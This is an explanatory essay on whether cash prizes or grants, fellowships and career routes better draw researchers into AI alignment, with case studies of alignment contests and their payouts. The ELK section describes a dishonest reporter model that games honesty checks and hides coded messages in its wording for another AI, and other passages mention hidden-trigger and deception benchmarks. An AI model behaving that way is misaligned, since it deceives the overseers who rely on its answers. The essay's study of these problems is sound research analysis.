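# Recognition, grants, fellowships and careers compared with cash prizes as ways to attract researchers to AI alignment

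## The incentives compared and what each is meant to achieve

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their designers and users intend. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that funds such research, thinks today's methods of training and controlling AI will probably not be enough for more capable systems, and it expects progress to need several disciplines, from cognitive science to information theory. Its call for proposals, *The Alignment Project*, therefore welcomed researchers "who may have never considered this topic before". Such researchers already have subjects, salaries and reputations elsewhere, so a funder has to give them a reason to move, or at least to try alignment for a few months. Some supporters of the field would offer large cash prizes, while others would rather spend the money on recognition, grants, fellowships and a route to a job.

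### Five kinds of incentive

The incentives differ in when the money comes, who loses if the work fails, and what the researcher gets besides money.

| Incentive | When payment comes | Who bears the risk of failure | What comes with the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inducement prize: a reward that a sponsor announces in advance, for reaching a stated goal or for the best entry by a deadline | After the work, to winners only | The entrant | Publicity for winners, sometimes data or advice during the contest |
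| Recognition prize: an award, such as a medal or best-paper award, for work that somebody has already done | After the work, sometimes with no cash at all | The researcher, or whoever paid for the work | Standing among peers |
| Grant: money for a proposed project, whatever the result | Before the work | The funder | Time, and often equipment or computing |
| Fellowship: a fixed period of paid research | During the work | Mostly the funder | Usually a mentor, colleagues and computing |
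| Career pathway: a sequence of steps, such as course, fellowship and job, that a newcomer can expect to follow into a field | At each paid step | The funder or employer within a step, the newcomer between steps | Credentials and prospects |

Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser (2024), in *Designing Scientific Grants*, describe grants as a push and prizes as a pull. A grant lowers the cost of research in some broad area and leaves the exact topic and method to the researcher. A prize rewards only completed work on a question that the prize-giver values. In a contest, the contestants pay for the attempts that fail. Schooner and Castellano (2014), in *Prizes! Innovating, Risk Shifting, and Avoiding Contracts and Grants*, point out that losing a contest usually costs far more than an unsuccessful grant application.

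Grant applicants can also work without reward. The Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million to which OpenAI contributed about £5.6 million, drew over 800 applications in its first round. It funded 60 of them, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. More than nine in ten applicants therefore received no funding, but most of them lost only the time they spent writing a first proposal.

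The sponsor of an inducement prize also has to define in advance what counts as winning. This is easy when the goal is a proof. The Wolfskehl Prize, offered from 1908 for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, went to Andrew Wiles in 1997, after mathematicians had accepted his proof as complete. A contest with a deadline can have a vaguer aim because the judges can compare whatever entries they receive, though none may be good. Grants don't require the funder to define success in advance. Azoulay and Li (2022), in *Scientific Grant Funding*, define them as upfront payments for research output that no contract could fully specify, and the funder cannot ask for the money back if the project fails.

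A fellowship is much like a grant to a person instead of a project. Azoulay and Li give the example of Sergey Brin, who held a dissertation fellowship from the US National Science Foundation when he and Larry Page designed the prototype search engine that became Google. In alignment, Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026) describes one that runs from September 2026 to February 2027. OpenAI gives each fellow a monthly stipend, computing support, a mentor from its staff, a group of peers and a workspace in Berkeley. It requires no particular academic credentials, and it takes applicants from social science and cybersecurity as well as computer science. In return it expects a substantial output by the end, such as a paper or a dataset.

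A career pathway depends on having enough separate programmes that lead from one to the next, because no single funder offers a whole pathway. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists courses, fellowships, residencies and job boards for people outside the usual academic and company hiring routes. Most of the programmes recruit once or twice a year, with short application windows, so a newcomer who finishes one step may wait months for the next. Programmes can also end. For example, the UK AI Security Institute has closed applications to the Alignment Project and thinks a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, though it plans other academic grants.

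Grants and fellowships also pay, so "non-monetary" is a loose name for them. It refers to what they offer besides pay: time, mentoring, credentials, colleagues and prospects. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027* comes close to being purely non-monetary. It covers neither tuition nor living costs, but fellows get $7,000 a year for conferences and computing, $600 for wellbeing and productivity, and invitations to events, including some for senior researchers. Cash prizes, in turn, can bring recognition. Schooner and Castellano quote a winner of the Goldcorp Challenge, a mining company's contest, who said that the prize barely covered expenses but that the recognition would otherwise have taken the firm years to earn. Funders are therefore choosing a mixture of cash and other benefits.

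### Four outcomes

Supporters tend to praise each incentive for different things. *Prize competitions*, a guide from the US General Services Administration (GSA), lists easier participation, new talent and payment only for the best results among the advantages of contests over grants. Challenge Works (2026), which organises prizes, stresses unconventional entrants and outside investment worth several times the total prize money. Anthropic, an AI company, reports that more than 200 people have taken part in its fellowship since early 2025 and that over 65% of them have published work from it.

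These incentives can affect how many people take part, who they are, how good their work is, and whether they stay in the field. Evidence about one of these outcomes is poor evidence about the others. The Alignment Project received applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, which is good evidence of wide interest but not yet evidence about the research. Anthropic's figure measures fellows' output, not retention, which is the share of fellows still working on AI safety a year or two later.

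Sorting is a reward's effect on who takes part, which is easy to mistake for its effect on how people work. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, tried to separate the two. They offered a national sample of US professors a hypothetical grant, varied its size and length at random, and asked how it would change their research strategy. Making the grant 15–30% larger or longer changed the chance of choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage points. Professors differed in how they valued money against time, so changing the terms would change who wanted the grant. Myers and Tham conclude that grant design matters more for who seeks funding than for what they do with it. The grants were hypothetical and the professors already had careers, so the result may not carry over to newcomers or to prizes.

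Retention gets less attention in discussions of contests, though speakers raised it at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *The Role of Inducement Prizes* (2020). Philip Brookins, of the Max Planck Institute for Research on Collective Goods, asked whether people who had spent time and materials on a losing entry would enter another contest, and raised the possibility of reimbursing more of them. Niki Kittur of Carnegie Mellon University described a contest whose organisers invited the losers to advise the finalists. About 85% expressed interest and more than 40% took part. That is encouraging, but helping a rival team for a while is a much smaller commitment than changing fields.

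Participation in a prize contest can rise while the quality of entries falls. Suppose a funder offers $10,000 for the best method of detecting when an AI model deceives its users. Forty people enter, most of them specialists who spend several weeks on it, and the judges find ten entries worth pursuing. The next year the funder raises the prize to $50,000 and advertises widely, and 400 people enter, most of whom spend only a weekend on their entries. The prize money per entrant drops from $250 to $125, and half the specialists stay away. The judges have no more hours than before, so they can give each entry only a tenth of the attention. They find six worth pursuing, which lowers the share of useful entries from 25% to 1.5%.

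The winning entry might still be better than the previous year's. A funder who needs one solution should care about the best entry, while one who hopes to recruit entrants should care about how many of them are good.

All four outcomes raise the question of additional work, meaning work that would not have happened without the incentive. The economist Williams writes in *Innovation inducement prizes* that the fundamental problem in evaluating prizes is estimating what researchers would have done without the prize. A contest can attract many excellent entries and add very little if the entrants had already written the papers.

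### When a person enters

A simple condition ties the incentives to the decision to take part. A person enters a contest if

pV + R + I > c

where p is the chance of winning, V the prize, R the expected gain in reputation, I the value of the work to the person, and c the cost of the time. Everything except p is in dollars. The condition is a cut-down version of the payoff that Bénabou and Tirole (2006), in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, use to model acts such as volunteering and giving blood, with a chance of winning added.

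Suppose a researcher would have to give up $8,000 worth of time and has a one-in-ten chance of winning. If she cares only about money, R and I are zero and the prize must be at least $80,000 to cover her time, since 0.1 × $80,000 = $8,000. If reputation and interest in the problem are together worth $6,000 to her, money has to make up only the remaining $2,000, and a $20,000 prize is enough.

Each dollar of R or I has replaced ten dollars of prize money, but this holds only for benefits that every entrant receives, such as useful feedback or new colleagues. If only the winner gains reputation, an entrant must multiply its value by p as well, so a medal has to be worth $20,000 to the winner to replace a $20,000 cheque.

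For a sponsor, a $20,000 purse that draws ten equally good entrants brings in $80,000 worth of time. The entrants' own interest and hopes of reputation account for the $60,000 difference. Challenge Works' point about outside investment depends on the same kind of gap between what a sponsor pays and what entrants put in.

With a grant, the researcher first decides whether to write a proposal, and does the project only if it is funded. Suppose the proposal costs her $500 of time, her chance of winning the grant is again one in ten, and the grant pays exactly the $8,000 that the project costs her. Winning is then worth $6,000 to her, all from reputation and her interest in the work. Her expected gain is $600, which is more than the proposal costs, so she applies. If she fails, she loses $500 instead of $8,000. The funder gets one project for $8,000, compared with ten attempts for $20,000 in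 the contest, and has to choose the project before seeing any results.

The formula treats a one-in-ten chance of $20,000 as equal to $2,000 in hand, but most people with rent to pay would prefer the $2,000. It also ignores savings. Azoulay and Li note that prizes require entrants to put up their own capital and carry the risk, which limits who can afford to try. Williams reports a similar worry that academics may be able to work towards a prize only if another source already supports the research. The formula's terms are also not independent, because payment can change I. If payment weakens a motive people already had and their effort or participation falls as a result, the effect is called crowding out.

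The chance of winning also depends on how many people enter. In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million for a better film-recommendation algorithm, and over 2,000 teams entered, according to Azoulay and Li, which is less than $500 of prize money per team. If all entrants are equally good and care only about money, people keep entering until the prize divided by the number of entrants falls to c. With c at $8,000, a prize of $80,000 supports ten entrants and a prize of $160,000 supports twenty, each with half the chance of winning. The larger prize attracts more attempts but doesn't raise anyone's expected winnings.

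Strict conditions also lower p. In 1994 the Rockefeller Foundation offered $1 million for a cheap, quick test for gonorrhoea and chlamydia, and nobody claimed it. Williams reports one explanation, which is that the foundation set too many requirements: the test had to be 99% accurate, cost under 25 cents a use, and give results that a health worker with a primary education and two hours' training could read. It is hard to know whether a larger prize would have produced the test. Williams thinks that no prize has a single correct size, below which no research happens and above which extra money is wasted. One reason may be that p, R, I and c in the entry condition differ from person to person, so each person has a different threshold.

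## What alignment research contests have paid and attracted

In November 2017 Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev, two regular writers on the online forum LessWrong, started the AI Alignment Prize, a contest funded by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. The organisers asked for technical, philosophical or strategic ideas, accepted blog posts as well as papers, and promised at least $5,000 for the first round.

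### The AI Alignment Prize, round by round

Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano (2018), in *Announcement*, reported over 40 entries in the contest's first round, more than they had hoped for. They tripled the prize money to $15,000, which six winners shared. Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) received 37 entries in the second round and again paid $15,000, more than the $10,000 they had promised. Entries then dropped sharply, and the organisers closed the prize in January 2019.

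| Round | Open for entries | Entries | Awards | Paid | Paid per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 November to 31 December 2017 | Over 40 | 6 | $15,000 | About $375 |
| 2 | 15 January to 1 April 2018 | 37 | 5 | $15,000 | $405 |
| 3 | 15 April to 30 June 2018 | 12 | 2 | $10,000 | $833 |
| 4 | 15 July to 31 December 2018 | 10 | 4 | $20,000 | $2,000 |

The four rounds listed in LessWrong's summary of the prize add up to $60,000, as do the amounts the organisers announced, but the summary gives the total as $50,000.

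The last column is hard to reconcile with the view that entrants came for the money. If equally good entrants cared only about cash, the entry condition implies that people would enter until the prize money per entrant fell to the cost of entering. The first round drew forty entries for $15,000, which implies a cost of about $375 each. At that cost, the last round's $20,000 should have drawn 53 entries. It drew ten, even though it stayed open for 24 weeks, compared with eight for the first round.

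When they entered, entrants knew the minimum that the organisers had promised, but not the final payouts. The minimum was $5,000 in the first round and $10,000 in the second and third. The promised money per entry also rose, from $125 to $270 to $833, while the number of entries fell.

### Why entries fell

Slepnev thought novelty had drawn people to the early rounds and then worn off. Readers' interest did not fade in the same way. The four results posts listed on LessWrong's page *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize* have 81, 64, 93 and 74 points from readers' votes. But a vote takes a second and an entry can take weeks, so people may have stayed glad that the prize existed while losing the urge to enter.

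The early rounds may also have used up a stock of existing work, which researchers could not replenish in time for a new round every eleven weeks. Scott Garrabrant, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), won the first round with a post that had sat one-fifth written in his drafts folder for months. At least two entrants in the second round submitted papers they had put online before it opened.

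One entrant gave a different explanation, saying that about 30 people who would not normally have tried alignment research did so early on, but gave up when they saw that the winning entries were more polished than anything they could hope to produce. The entrant had felt the same way in the second round and would probably have stopped if the prize had been the only motive. Another commenter suspected that people disliked competing with professionals who already had funding.

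The list of winners gives some support to both. Four of the six first-round winners already worked at research organisations in the field. Over the four rounds, 14 people shared 17 awards. Three of them won more than half of all the money: Vanessa Kosoy of MIRI ($11,500), the doctoral student Alex Turner ($10,000), and Garrabrant ($9,000 plus a share of another $7,500).

Money could still partly explain entrants' behavior if some became discouraged, because they were clearly not equally good. An amateur who entered the first round hoping for an average share of $375 might look at the winners and decide that the real chance of a $2,000 award was one in fifty, which gives an expected value of $40. Even someone who cared only about money would then have a good reason to stop entering.

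Capable people outside the field stayed away, and the size of the prizes may explain why. Four of the ten entries in the last round won something, and the average award was $5,000, so the average entrant could expect about $2,000. But a member of the forum's staff thought a winning entry would take about a month's work. If a month of a researcher's time is worth $8,000, the prizes were too small to attract outsiders, and those who did enter must have had other reasons or somebody else paying their salary.

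Slepnev similarly came to think the prize was too small in both money and prestige, and doubted that anyone would do good safety work for a chance at $5,000. He thought prestige attracted people more than money did, but that it fell as entries fell, which discouraged people from entering the next round. He expected that offering ten times the money would attract mostly bad entries.

Commenters objected that the prize had been small from the start, so its size could not explain a decline. One pointed out that fewer entries mean better odds for each entrant, so the number of entries should level off above zero. The small drop from 12 entries in the third round to 10 in the fourth may be the start of this, but the fourth round was more than twice as long, which might have kept the number from falling further.

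Others thought the organisers had stopped too soon. In their view, a new prize at first rewards established researchers for work they would have done anyway. Promising newcomers respond only once they believe the money will keep coming, and they may need more than a year to catch up. A few such people had hoped to enter later. One had missed the last deadline and was preparing for the next round, and another was a student who wanted to get further into a PhD first.

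Running the contest also took time, and LessWrong lists this and the lack of prestige as the contest's two bottlenecks. Slepnev suggested closing it. He didn't enjoy running a project that wasn't growing, and he had no good ideas for making it grow.

### Additional work

Two winners credit the prize with work they might not otherwise have done. Garrabrant said he would probably not have finished his winning post without the prize, and that finishing it started him writing in public. Kosoy won the third round with an essay on her research agenda. She thought she would probably not have written it, or would have written it much later, without the prize, because she is usually reluctant to publish anything that lacks substantial theorems.

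Their two first prizes came to $12,500, about a fifth of what the contest paid. That is a rough minimum for the money that went to additional work, since most winners didn't say either way. It also relies on two people's beliefs about their own motives, stated publicly to the organisers who had just paid them.

Some of the extra work did not lead to an entry. One reader began studying the philosophy of reference for the second round and planned to hurry to meet the deadline, but found that the reading led nowhere. Another began putting real effort into alignment after the first results. This reader was confident that the money was not the reason, and guessed that it was because the prize had shown that serious researchers wanted ideas from amateurs.

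Other people reported no effect. One had considered writing more in the hope of winning a prize but did no extra work. Another lost interest after the first round because the contest seemed to have become a way of paying for the best recent research, even if it would have been done anyway.

The forum staff member noticed that every winner either worked on alignment full time or had support that let them do so. Turner replied that he had been busy with coursework and research on designing molecules. He had worked on his third-round entry for five to ten hours a week, partly on walks and in dull classes. But he had developed the idea for an internship application to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), an academic research centre, and had extended it for a statistics course. So a career step, the internship application, had prompted work that later won prize money. The prize then brought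 him a little recognition when CHAI (2019) announced on its website that its former intern had won an award in the fourth round.

The sharpest dispute was over the winner of the second round, a 67-page paper by Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter. One reader saw no point in rewarding a paper that was already under way if the aim was to stimulate new work. Christiano, who funded the prize, answered that he wanted a world in which good alignment research reliably gets funding. He said that paying only for work that would not have happened without the prize would save him some money at the expense of researchers. He also thought that every winner would then have to make it look as though the prize had made the difference, and that nobody could check whether it had.

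This is a reasonable defence of a recognition prize, which the contest partly was. Everitt wrote that the recognition mattered more to him than the money. But a funder can't use this defence to judge what an inducement prize would achieve.

### The ELK prize

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano went on to found, ran a contest in January and February 2022 on a much narrower problem, eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). ELK means getting truthful answers from an AI model about things that it has learned but people cannot check.

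ARC's standard example is a vault containing a diamond. One model, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show. Another, the reporter, answers questions about what has really happened, such as whether the diamond is still there. People can train the reporter only on cases they understand. In those cases, an honest reporter, which translates what the predictor has computed, gives the same answers as a reporter that says what a person watching the camera would believe. Their answers differ when a thief tampers with the camera, and by then it is too late to train the reporter differently. ARC wanted a training method that would reliably produce the honest reporter.

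In ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the judging worked like a game between a builder, who proposes a method, and a breaker, who describes a possible situation in which it fails. ARC offered $5,000 for any method that survived all the counterexamples published so far. A method could earn $50,000 if ARC had not considered it before and it either looked promising enough or required a new idea to break.

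Some entrants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers are sensitive to the predictor's internal state. A dishonest reporter can get round this by using that state as a source of random numbers to pick any story that fits the camera footage. ARC had already published this counterexample, so the best of these proposals got only honourable mentions. Others proposed rewarding a reporter whose answers are useful to a second AI, but a dishonest reporter could then hide a code in its choice of words. Entrants who found ways to block such simple codes won full prizes, because to break their methods ARC had to make the further pessimistic assumption that the reporter could hide its code in details of the world that the camera footage leaves open.

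ARC received 197 proposals. It gave 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000, or about $1,390 per proposal. Nobody won $50,000. Several proposals contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to ARC, but most explored approaches it had already considered, and it had underestimated how much people would converge on the same ideas. ARC admitted that, even with such explicit rules, it made many fuzzy judgements and applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest.

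*ELK First Round Contest Winners* covers the 30 proposals that ARC received before 14 January in its contest on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). They came from 25 people, eight of whom shared $70,000. Another 167 proposals arrived over the following month and earned about half as much each on average. Later proposals faced a harder test because they also had to address any new counterexamples ARC published during the contest.

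One participant spent 20 to 30 hours on proposals that would have earned $15,000 had the participant been eligible for a prize, and said that much of the work felt like leisure. A winner of that amount who worked as long would have made $500 to $750 an hour. If the average entrant spent as long, ARC paid roughly $46 to $70 per hour of work across all entrants. That is cheap for skilled researchers, but one person's hours are weak evidence for the average.

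The contest had modest results as a way of buying ideas. When ARC published further work on the problem the next year, a moderator of the forum could not recall any prize-winning solution that had been both very promising and new. But Karnofsky (2022) wrote in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* that the contest existed mostly to find researchers ARC might hire. ARC then consisted of Christiano and one colleague, and it worried that good candidates were ruling themselves out by overestimating how much experience they needed.

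The convergence was useful for recruitment, because an outsider who reinvents an organisation's ideas in 25 hours has shown a talent for its kind of research, even if the organisation has no further use for the ideas. Entrants were competing for the attention of a possible employer as well as for cash, so the 197 proposals are weak evidence of what the cash alone would have attracted.

### Contests with other tasks and judges

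The Inverse Scaling Prize, also in 2022, offered up to $250,000, including a grand prize of $100,000, for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. The organisers could run each submitted task on models of several sizes and see whether the scores fell, so they relied less on opinion than ARC did. The contest drew just under a hundred entries. The judges gave eleven third prizes of $5,000 and no first or second prizes, which left nearly $200,000 unspent. Researchers at Google later tried the eleven winning tasks on larger models and found that only four still showed the pattern.

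The AI Alignment Awards offered prizes of up to $100,000 for essays on two of the field's least settled problems. One was goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI learns a goal that fits its training but differs from the intended one in other situations. The other was corrigibility, which means that an AI lets people correct it or shut it down. The organisers agreed that precise grading criteria would be better in principle, but thought that nobody had yet defined the problems well enough to write any.

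These contests relied on expert judges. *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest* (2023) includes comments from one of them, the alignment researcher John Wentworth. One entry sketches a mathematical framework for how each value an AI learns depends on the values it learned before. Its author hopes an improved version could predict the outcome of training. Whether such a sketch deserves thousands of dollars depends on the judge's view of the whole field. Some readers wanted judges with stronger credentials in machine learning, and one thought large sums awarded by a small circle would look suspicious to outsiders.

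Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, ran a contest in 2023 to find challenges to its own views about the risks of advanced AI. It received 135 entries and awarded six prizes of $25,000 to $50,000, totaling $225,000. Outside the contest, it awarded a $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for a study the institute had already completed. A few months earlier, it had recommended $6.3 million in grants for the institute's future research, about 84 times the amount of that prize.

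The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, ran SafeBench, a contest for benchmarks, which are standard tests for measuring and comparing AI models. In 2025 it divided $250,000 among eight winners. The three that won $50,000 each tested hacking ability, resistance to malicious instructions hidden in the data an AI agent reads, and hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. Researchers can judge a benchmark by using it, which is a great advantage over an essay. But all three had appeared as academic papers in 2024, and their authors had the usual academic reasons to write them, so it is hard to say how much of the work the prizes prompted.

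The choice of topic probably affects who enters alignment contests. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, reported in 2022 that participation in the Center for AI Safety's earlier contests depended heavily on whether the topic was part of mainstream research. It suggested that funders wait for a well-cited paper defining a problem before offering a very large prize for solving it. A machine-learning researcher can publish a benchmark even if it doesn't win, but a losing proposal for the Eliciting Latent Knowledge (ELK) contest has few other uses.

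Prize money has kept growing. In August 2025 OpenAI offered $500,000 on Kaggle, a website for data-science contests, to people who found previously unknown flaws in one of its open-weight models, including deception and cheating on tasks.

### Entries written by AI

Nearly every entry counted from 2017 to 2022 came from a person who had given up some time, but that is no longer a safe assumption for newer contests. In a forecasting contest that Scott Alexander described in *Open Thread 419*, one bot came 9th and another came 11th out of 2,975 entrants, most of them human. The organisers ranked the bots together with the people and identified them as bots, and Alexander offered to write about whoever had built them.

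Open admission works well in forecasting because events determine the scores and an extra entrant adds no work for the judges. In an alignment contest, somebody has to read the entries. The first round of the AI Alignment Prize drew about 40 entries for $15,000 in prize money, an implied cost of $375 each. If AI cuts the cost of a plausible entry to $20, the same prize money could attract 750. The judges would need 375 hours to read them at half an hour each, and the number of entries would be a very poor measure of how many people had become interested in alignment.

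Under ARC's 2022 rules, entrants had little to gain from flooding the contest. Anyone could submit several proposals, but ARC promised only what the best one would have earned alone. Contest organisers could also ask entrants to disclose their use of AI, or interview the finalists.

Entrants' use of AI matters more when a funder is looking for future colleagues, because a well-written proposal is now weak evidence of what the entrant understands. A funder who wants a better training method should be happy to pay for one that an AI found.

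### What the totals can show

| Contest | What entrants submitted | Entries | Paid | Paid per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize, four rounds | Any alignment idea | About 100 | $60,000 | About $600 |
| Inverse Scaling Prize | A task with test data | Just under 100 | $55,000 | About $560 |
| AI Worldviews Contest (Open Philanthropy) | An essay | 135 | $225,000 | $1,670 |
| ELK prize | A training method | 197 | $274,000 | $1,390 |

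The two contests that paid about four times as much got more entries, but this doesn't show that the money attracted them, because people decide to enter based on what a contest offers, before anyone knows what it will pay. The Inverse Scaling Prize offered up to $250,000 and drew no more entries than the AI Alignment Prize did with $60,000. The AI Alignment Prize's highest-paying round also had the fewest entries of any of its rounds.

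The contests also differed in other ways. The field grew between 2018 and 2022, ARC's contest offered entrants a chance of being noticed by an employer, and building a dataset takes different skills from writing an essay. The contests counted entries differently too. Garrabrant offered four posts for the second round and let the judges choose among them, and they accepted all four as his entry, while ARC counted 30 proposals from 25 people.

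Prizes of a few thousand dollars have attracted dozens of entries at least once, and some winners wrote things they would not have written otherwise. There is much less evidence on whether anyone stayed in the field. In a 2022 study, Rethink Priorities listed the success of earlier safety contests among the things funders still needed to learn about, and proposed surveying experts. Surveying entrants would also help, especially those who entered once and never returned.

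Even a good survey would leave the effect of prize size unclear, because people are poor judges of what they would have done for a different sum. An organiser could measure the effect by advertising the same contest to two randomly chosen groups, with a larger prize for one, and comparing who entered and what they submitted, but none of these contests did so.

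## The case for large cash prizes

Supporters of large prizes can fairly say that nobody has tried their idea. They propose inducement prizes of millions or even billions of dollars for results that would make advanced AI safer. Most winners of the early alignment contests received $20,000 or less, which is under three months' pay at $8,000 a month.

### The argument for a large purse

A funder who gives grants pays for attempts, most of which fail if the problem is hard, while a funder who offers a prize pays only if somebody succeeds. Kay (2011), in *Managing Innovation Prizes in Government*, describes the simplest form, in which the sponsor keeps the money if no entrant meets a set target by a deadline. Suppose a foundation thinks a reliable test for deception in AI models is worth $500 million to the world, and offers $100 million for one. It either gets the test for a fifth of that value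 or keeps its money. Delaney, in *AI safety prizes* (2026), makes the same case for paying after the fact, though he admits in a footnote that the winner might have done the work anyway.

The funder also doesn't have to pick the right person in advance. Delaney points out that researchers often know things about their own chances that they can't prove in an application. If trying for a $10 million prize costs $1 million and money is the only motive, researchers should enter if they put their chance of winning above one in ten and stay out otherwise. A grant committee can't sort people this way because it doesn't know their chances. Overconfident people will enter too, but mostly at their own expense.

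However, the funder needs to know what the result is worth. In theoretical work that Williams reviews, prizes beat patents when both sides know an invention's cost and value. Prizes may not beat patents when researchers know more about these than the sponsor, and the sponsor has to set the reward in advance. Patents are a poor alternative for most alignment research, but alignment funders also struggle to value results, since even experts disagree about which ones matter.

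Kay thinks well-designed prizes also attract students, independent inventors and new companies, who may take more risks than established organisations. As an example of a prize that found varied talent, Delaney gives the driverless-car races that DARPA, a US military research agency, began in 2004. No vehicle finished the first race, but five finished the second, and the leader of the winning team later helped found Google's self-driving car project. That team came from Stanford University, so the race seems to have redirected an expert rather than discovered an amateur, though an alignment funder would welcome either result.

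Supporters also hope that the sum will persuade people that the problem is serious, because few would put up $100 million for a problem they thought unimportant. Delaney expects publicity and prestige to draw out far more effort than the cash alone would justify. Rethink Priorities was less sure in its 2022 study of a very large alignment prize, because an earlier review by its staff had found only a weak correlation between large cash prizes and prestige.

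The National Research Council's *Concerning Federally Sponsored Inducement Prizes in Engineering and Science* (1999) argues that the further a goal lies from market opportunities, the larger the prize must be to attract contestants. AI companies will pay for models that follow instructions, but there is little market for a theory of how to control systems that nobody has built yet. This is another reason to think that an alignment prize would have to be large.

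Delaney also argues that if a donor's investments are growing very fast, paying a prize later could be more than twice as good as paying a grant now, and that by then AI may be able to help with the judging. One reader replied that this works only if the donor expects higher returns than the entrants do. A researcher who could double her own money in a year would value £2 million next year no more than £1 million today. A researcher with no savings might value it even less, because she needs income in the meantime.

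### Prizes as an income

When Mowshowitz and colleagues announced the end of the AI Alignment Prize, one commenter objected that more money "hasn't been tried hard enough yet". The commenter suspected a tipping point at which prizes would pay enough, and regularly enough, for a productive safety researcher to live on them. The commenter proposed that the sponsor drop fixed rounds and pay whenever a new result passed a quality threshold. The sponsor would deduct any salary or grant the winner had received for the work, leaving more for people without other support.

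Such a scheme would cost far more than the early contests. Suppose a researcher needs $100,000 a year, finishes two good pieces of work a year, and has an even chance of winning a prize for each. Each prize must be $100,000 for her to earn enough on average, and she would still earn nothing in one year out of four. Supporting fifty such researchers would cost $5 million a year, more than eighty times what the AI Alignment Prize paid in total. Slepnev, one of its organisers, thought that people usually won't work for a chance of money unless the sum is "stupidly large", and that such a sum would cause other problems.

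Another commenter wanted sponsors to promise to keep awarding prizes for a long time, because people will spend six months developing an idea only if they trust that they can still win a reward at the end. Even an announced prize may go unpaid. Beckstead, leopold and colleagues (2022), in *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, offered up to $1.5 million for work that changed the fund's views about AI. The fund's money came from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which filed for bankruptcy less than two months later. Beckstead, who had resigned by then, wrote that the fund was very unlikely to pay the prizes and suggested that entrants save their work for Open Philanthropy's contest, where the largest prize turned out to be $50,000.

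In *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work*, Harms (2026) announced $48,000 in awards for research on AI that accepts correction, after giving out $27,000 in July. The money went to about two dozen researchers, an average of roughly $3,000 each, and one of them, Rubi Hudson, won $14,000. Harms planned to give more than $60,000 in December and hopes the awards will become "regular, predictable, and large". So far he has chosen the winners himself, by a process he calls more ad hoc than he would like. These are recognition prizes, since the work already existed. They could become inducement prizes if researchers come to count on them.

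### Prizes, salaries and mixtures of the two

By 2022 some funders were discussing much larger sums. Karnofsky had asked what alignment result would merit a $1 billion prize, though Rethink Priorities describes the figure as largely a placeholder. The forum post *if there was a millennium equivalent prize for ai alignment* suggested prizes of $1 million to $10 million for important alignment problems. Its model was the Millennium Prizes, which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered since 2000 for seven famous mathematics problems, at $1 million each. The Future Fund had considered a prize for completely explaining how a neural network the size of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, works. All of these are true prizes, because a researcher who fails gets nothing.

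*Convincing All Capability Researchers*, also from 2022, proposed that a funder pay each of the thousand most respected AI researchers $1 million to spend three months on alignment. The funder would add $100 million if anyone proposed a solution that alignment researchers couldn't refute. Only the $100 million is a prize. The other $1 billion is salary, about $1,900 an hour for a 40-hour week, which the researchers would keep even if they achieved nothing.

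The proposal is meant to change the researchers' minds and assumes they will achieve nothing, since people who have tried hard at a problem and failed are more likely to agree that it is real. One commenter expected the opposite, that a thousand researchers would each decide they had solved alignment because they had never understood what was hard about it. Others pointed out that AI companies would resist losing their leading staff for three months, and suggested staggering the visits over two years or starting with the 50 most influential people. A small trial would cost much less, at $50 million plus any prize.

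Delaney's proposals from July 2026 include a grand prize, perhaps worth billions of dollars, for solving alignment. A varied panel of safety researchers would award it only if they agreed with high certainty that somebody had succeeded. He doubts that this is the best design, because progress will probably come in many small steps. He also suggests annual awards for the best safety papers, perhaps only for researchers outside the leading AI companies, because cash should motivate those researchers more.

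A reader of Delaney's essay proposed a prize for whoever did most to make things go well in each of the next ten years. For each of those years, ten successive juries, one a year, would each award $10 million. The 100 awards would total $1 billion over about two decades. Later juries could reward work whose value had taken years to become clear, but entrants would have to guess what people they had never met would admire up to ten years later.

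*pulling on ai safety with money*, another essay from 2026, proposes billions of dollars in prizes. Experts would first set a price on each goal, such as $1.2 billion for software that automatically traces how a model produces its answers. Investors would then pay a team's costs in return for a share of any winnings, as they do with start-ups, so that people without savings could compete. The donor would still be funding a prize, but most of the team would earn a salary. Investors, rather than the donor, would have to pick the likely winners.

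The essay was an entry in a much smaller contest. In *Blog prize for the big questions about AI*, Dwarkesh offered $20,000 and told entrants he was looking to hire a research collaborator.

### The price of an hour

Rethink Priorities tried to estimate what a very large prize would cost for each hour of research it attracted. The author spent about 16 hours on the study and warned that it probably contained mistakes, so the method is more useful than the cost estimates.

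The calculation starts from an estimate that people have spent 1 million hours on one Millennium problem, P versus NP, which asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Multiplying by seven gives 7 million hours for all the Millennium Prizes over roughly 20 years, or 350,000 a year. The author guessed that a reasonably successful alignment prize would attract half a year's worth, or 175,000 hours. That would add 5–6% to the 3.1 million hours the author estimated people had ever spent on AI safety.

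A $1 billion prize would then cost about $5,700 per hour of work, and a $100 million prize that attracted as much work would cost about $570 per hour. The author also gave a 5% chance that the prize would do a quarter as well as the Millennium Prizes.

| Purse | Cost per hour at one-fortieth of the Millennium hours | Cost per hour at one-quarter |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $5,700 | $570 |
| $100 million, attracting the same hours | $570 | $57 |
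| $100 million, attracting 80% of the hours | $710 | $71 |

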